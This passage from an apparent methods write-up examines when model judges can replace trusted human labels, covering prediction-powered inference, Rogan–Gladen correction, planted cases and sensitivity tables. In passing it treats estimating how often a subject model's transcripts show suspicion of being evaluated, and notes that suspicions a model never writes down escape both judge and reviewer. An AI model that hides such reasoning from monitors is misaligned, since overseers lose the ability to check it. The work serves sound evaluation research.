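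In experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, the possible reduction in trusted labels was nearly always less than half, and often much less. The main exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, such as when the judge already has the planted secret word.

The same algebra holds if right and wrong are swapped, so the limit also applies to rare conditions. If 10 in 1,000 transcripts contain a suspicion, the judge in the worked example is right on 94.9% of them, while a judge that marked every transcript negative would be right on 99%. The example judge's correlation with the truth is about 0.34, so using it could reduce the number of trusted labels needed to estimate how common suspicion is by at most 12%. If 100 in 1,000 contain a suspicion, the same judge could reduce that number by about half.

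A judge can save even fewer labels when two versions of a method are compared, because the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same items. With 80 labelled tasks, Li found that adding a judge narrowed the interval for the difference between two coding agents by only 5%. Using the Rogan–Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried on the chatbot comparisons was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although one was on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can help only if both are above about 85%.

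### When only planted cases have trusted labels

These corrections only work if researchers can get a trusted label for any item in the random sample, which is possible for some interpretability questions. A person can read a random sample of an oracle's descriptions and decide whether each one mentions an evaluation. Researchers can also run experiments on a random sample of natural items, as with the altered numbers in long multiplication. If the experiment is impractical to run on every item, they could use a judge or a probe on the rest and use PPI to combine the results.

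A reviewer can't provide a trusted label for a suspicion that the subject model never writes down, because the reviewer sees only what the judge sees. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) would still produce an estimate and a confidence interval, but it would estimate the share of transcripts in which the reviewer would infer a suspicion. If the reviewer and the judge both overlook unwritten suspicions, the adjustment leaves that error in place.

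Trusted labels for such facts usually come from planting them, and planted cases are not a random sample of natural ones. Using PPI with planted cases doesn't solve this problem. Fiedler shows that when the trusted labels come from a different model's answers, the only PPI weight that removes the bias is 1/*J*, and it works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. With that weight, PPI gives exactly the same result as Rogan–Gladen. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had a similar problem because its checked items were not a random sample of the items in its main comparison. A larger check would have narrowed the interval but would not have justified applying the error rates to the main set.

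*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on how researchers make the planted cases. The team had GPT-4o insert four kinds of mistake into correct answers and tested whether judges preferred the originals. On a difficult subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 59.2% when the flaw was an omitted qualification. When a second model inserted the mistakes, the judges' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same on the four measures the team reports. Planted cases may therefore be more useful for choosing a judge than for estimating its error rates on natural cases.

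Researchers in this position can still report useful results, the simplest being the score on the planted cases alone, with a description of how they made those cases. For example, trusted labels fully support the claim that "the oracle named 65% of secret words in models trained to give hints." If there are too many planted cases to check, a random sample of them is enough for PPI, because the claim is only about planted cases.

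For natural cases, they can calculate how the answer depends on the unknown error rate. This table keeps the judge's score at 62% and its sensitivity at 0.85:

| Judge's specificity on natural cases | Oracle's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| **0.95** | 71% |
| **0.90 (measured on planted cases)** | 69% |
| **0.80** | 65% |
| **0.70** | 58% |
| **0.60** | 49% |

The claim that the oracle is right more than half the time holds unless the judge's specificity is below 0.61. The claim that it is right more than two-thirds of the time fails if specificity is below 0.84. If sensitivity can also vary, from 0.80 to 0.90, and specificity can range from 0.75 to 0.95, the oracle's accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 76%.

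The same approach works for comparisons. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* allowed the rate in each condition to be wrong by up to five percentage points, so the difference between two conditions could be wrong by up to ten. Only one of the three differences kept its sign, ranging from −26.7 to −6.7 points. The five-point limit was illustrative, not an estimate of the judge's actual error, so the result shows how large the error could be without changing each conclusion.

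To choose the range, researchers can plant the same kind of fact in several ways, measure the judge's error rates on all but one of them, and use those rates to correct the results on the one left out. Ameur and colleagues report that when an earlier team did this with web-browsing agents, the errors in the corrected success rates ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points. This spread gives a rough idea of how far off a correction can be when error rates from some planted cases are applied to another. Natural cases may differ from all the planted ones, so their range should probably be wider.

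If some natural items closely resemble the planted ones, researchers can correct the results for those items and assume nothing about the rest. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, 80% of an oracle's answers are of a kind that the planted cases cover. After correction, the right answers in that group make up 44.5% of all the oracle's answers. The other 20% could all be wrong or all be right, so the oracle's overall accuracy is between 44.5% and 64.5%, before allowing for sampling error. The true value in the example is 52.5%. Applying the covered items' error rates to the rest gives 43.1%, which is outside the range.

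A probe's sensitivity on natural cases is harder to estimate, because researchers have to assume that the overlap between the probe's and the judge's errors carries over to those cases, as well as the judge's two error rates. If they can't justify the assumption about overlap, they can only say that the sensitivity of the probe in the worked example is between 34% and 94%, even if the judge's error rates carry over perfectly.
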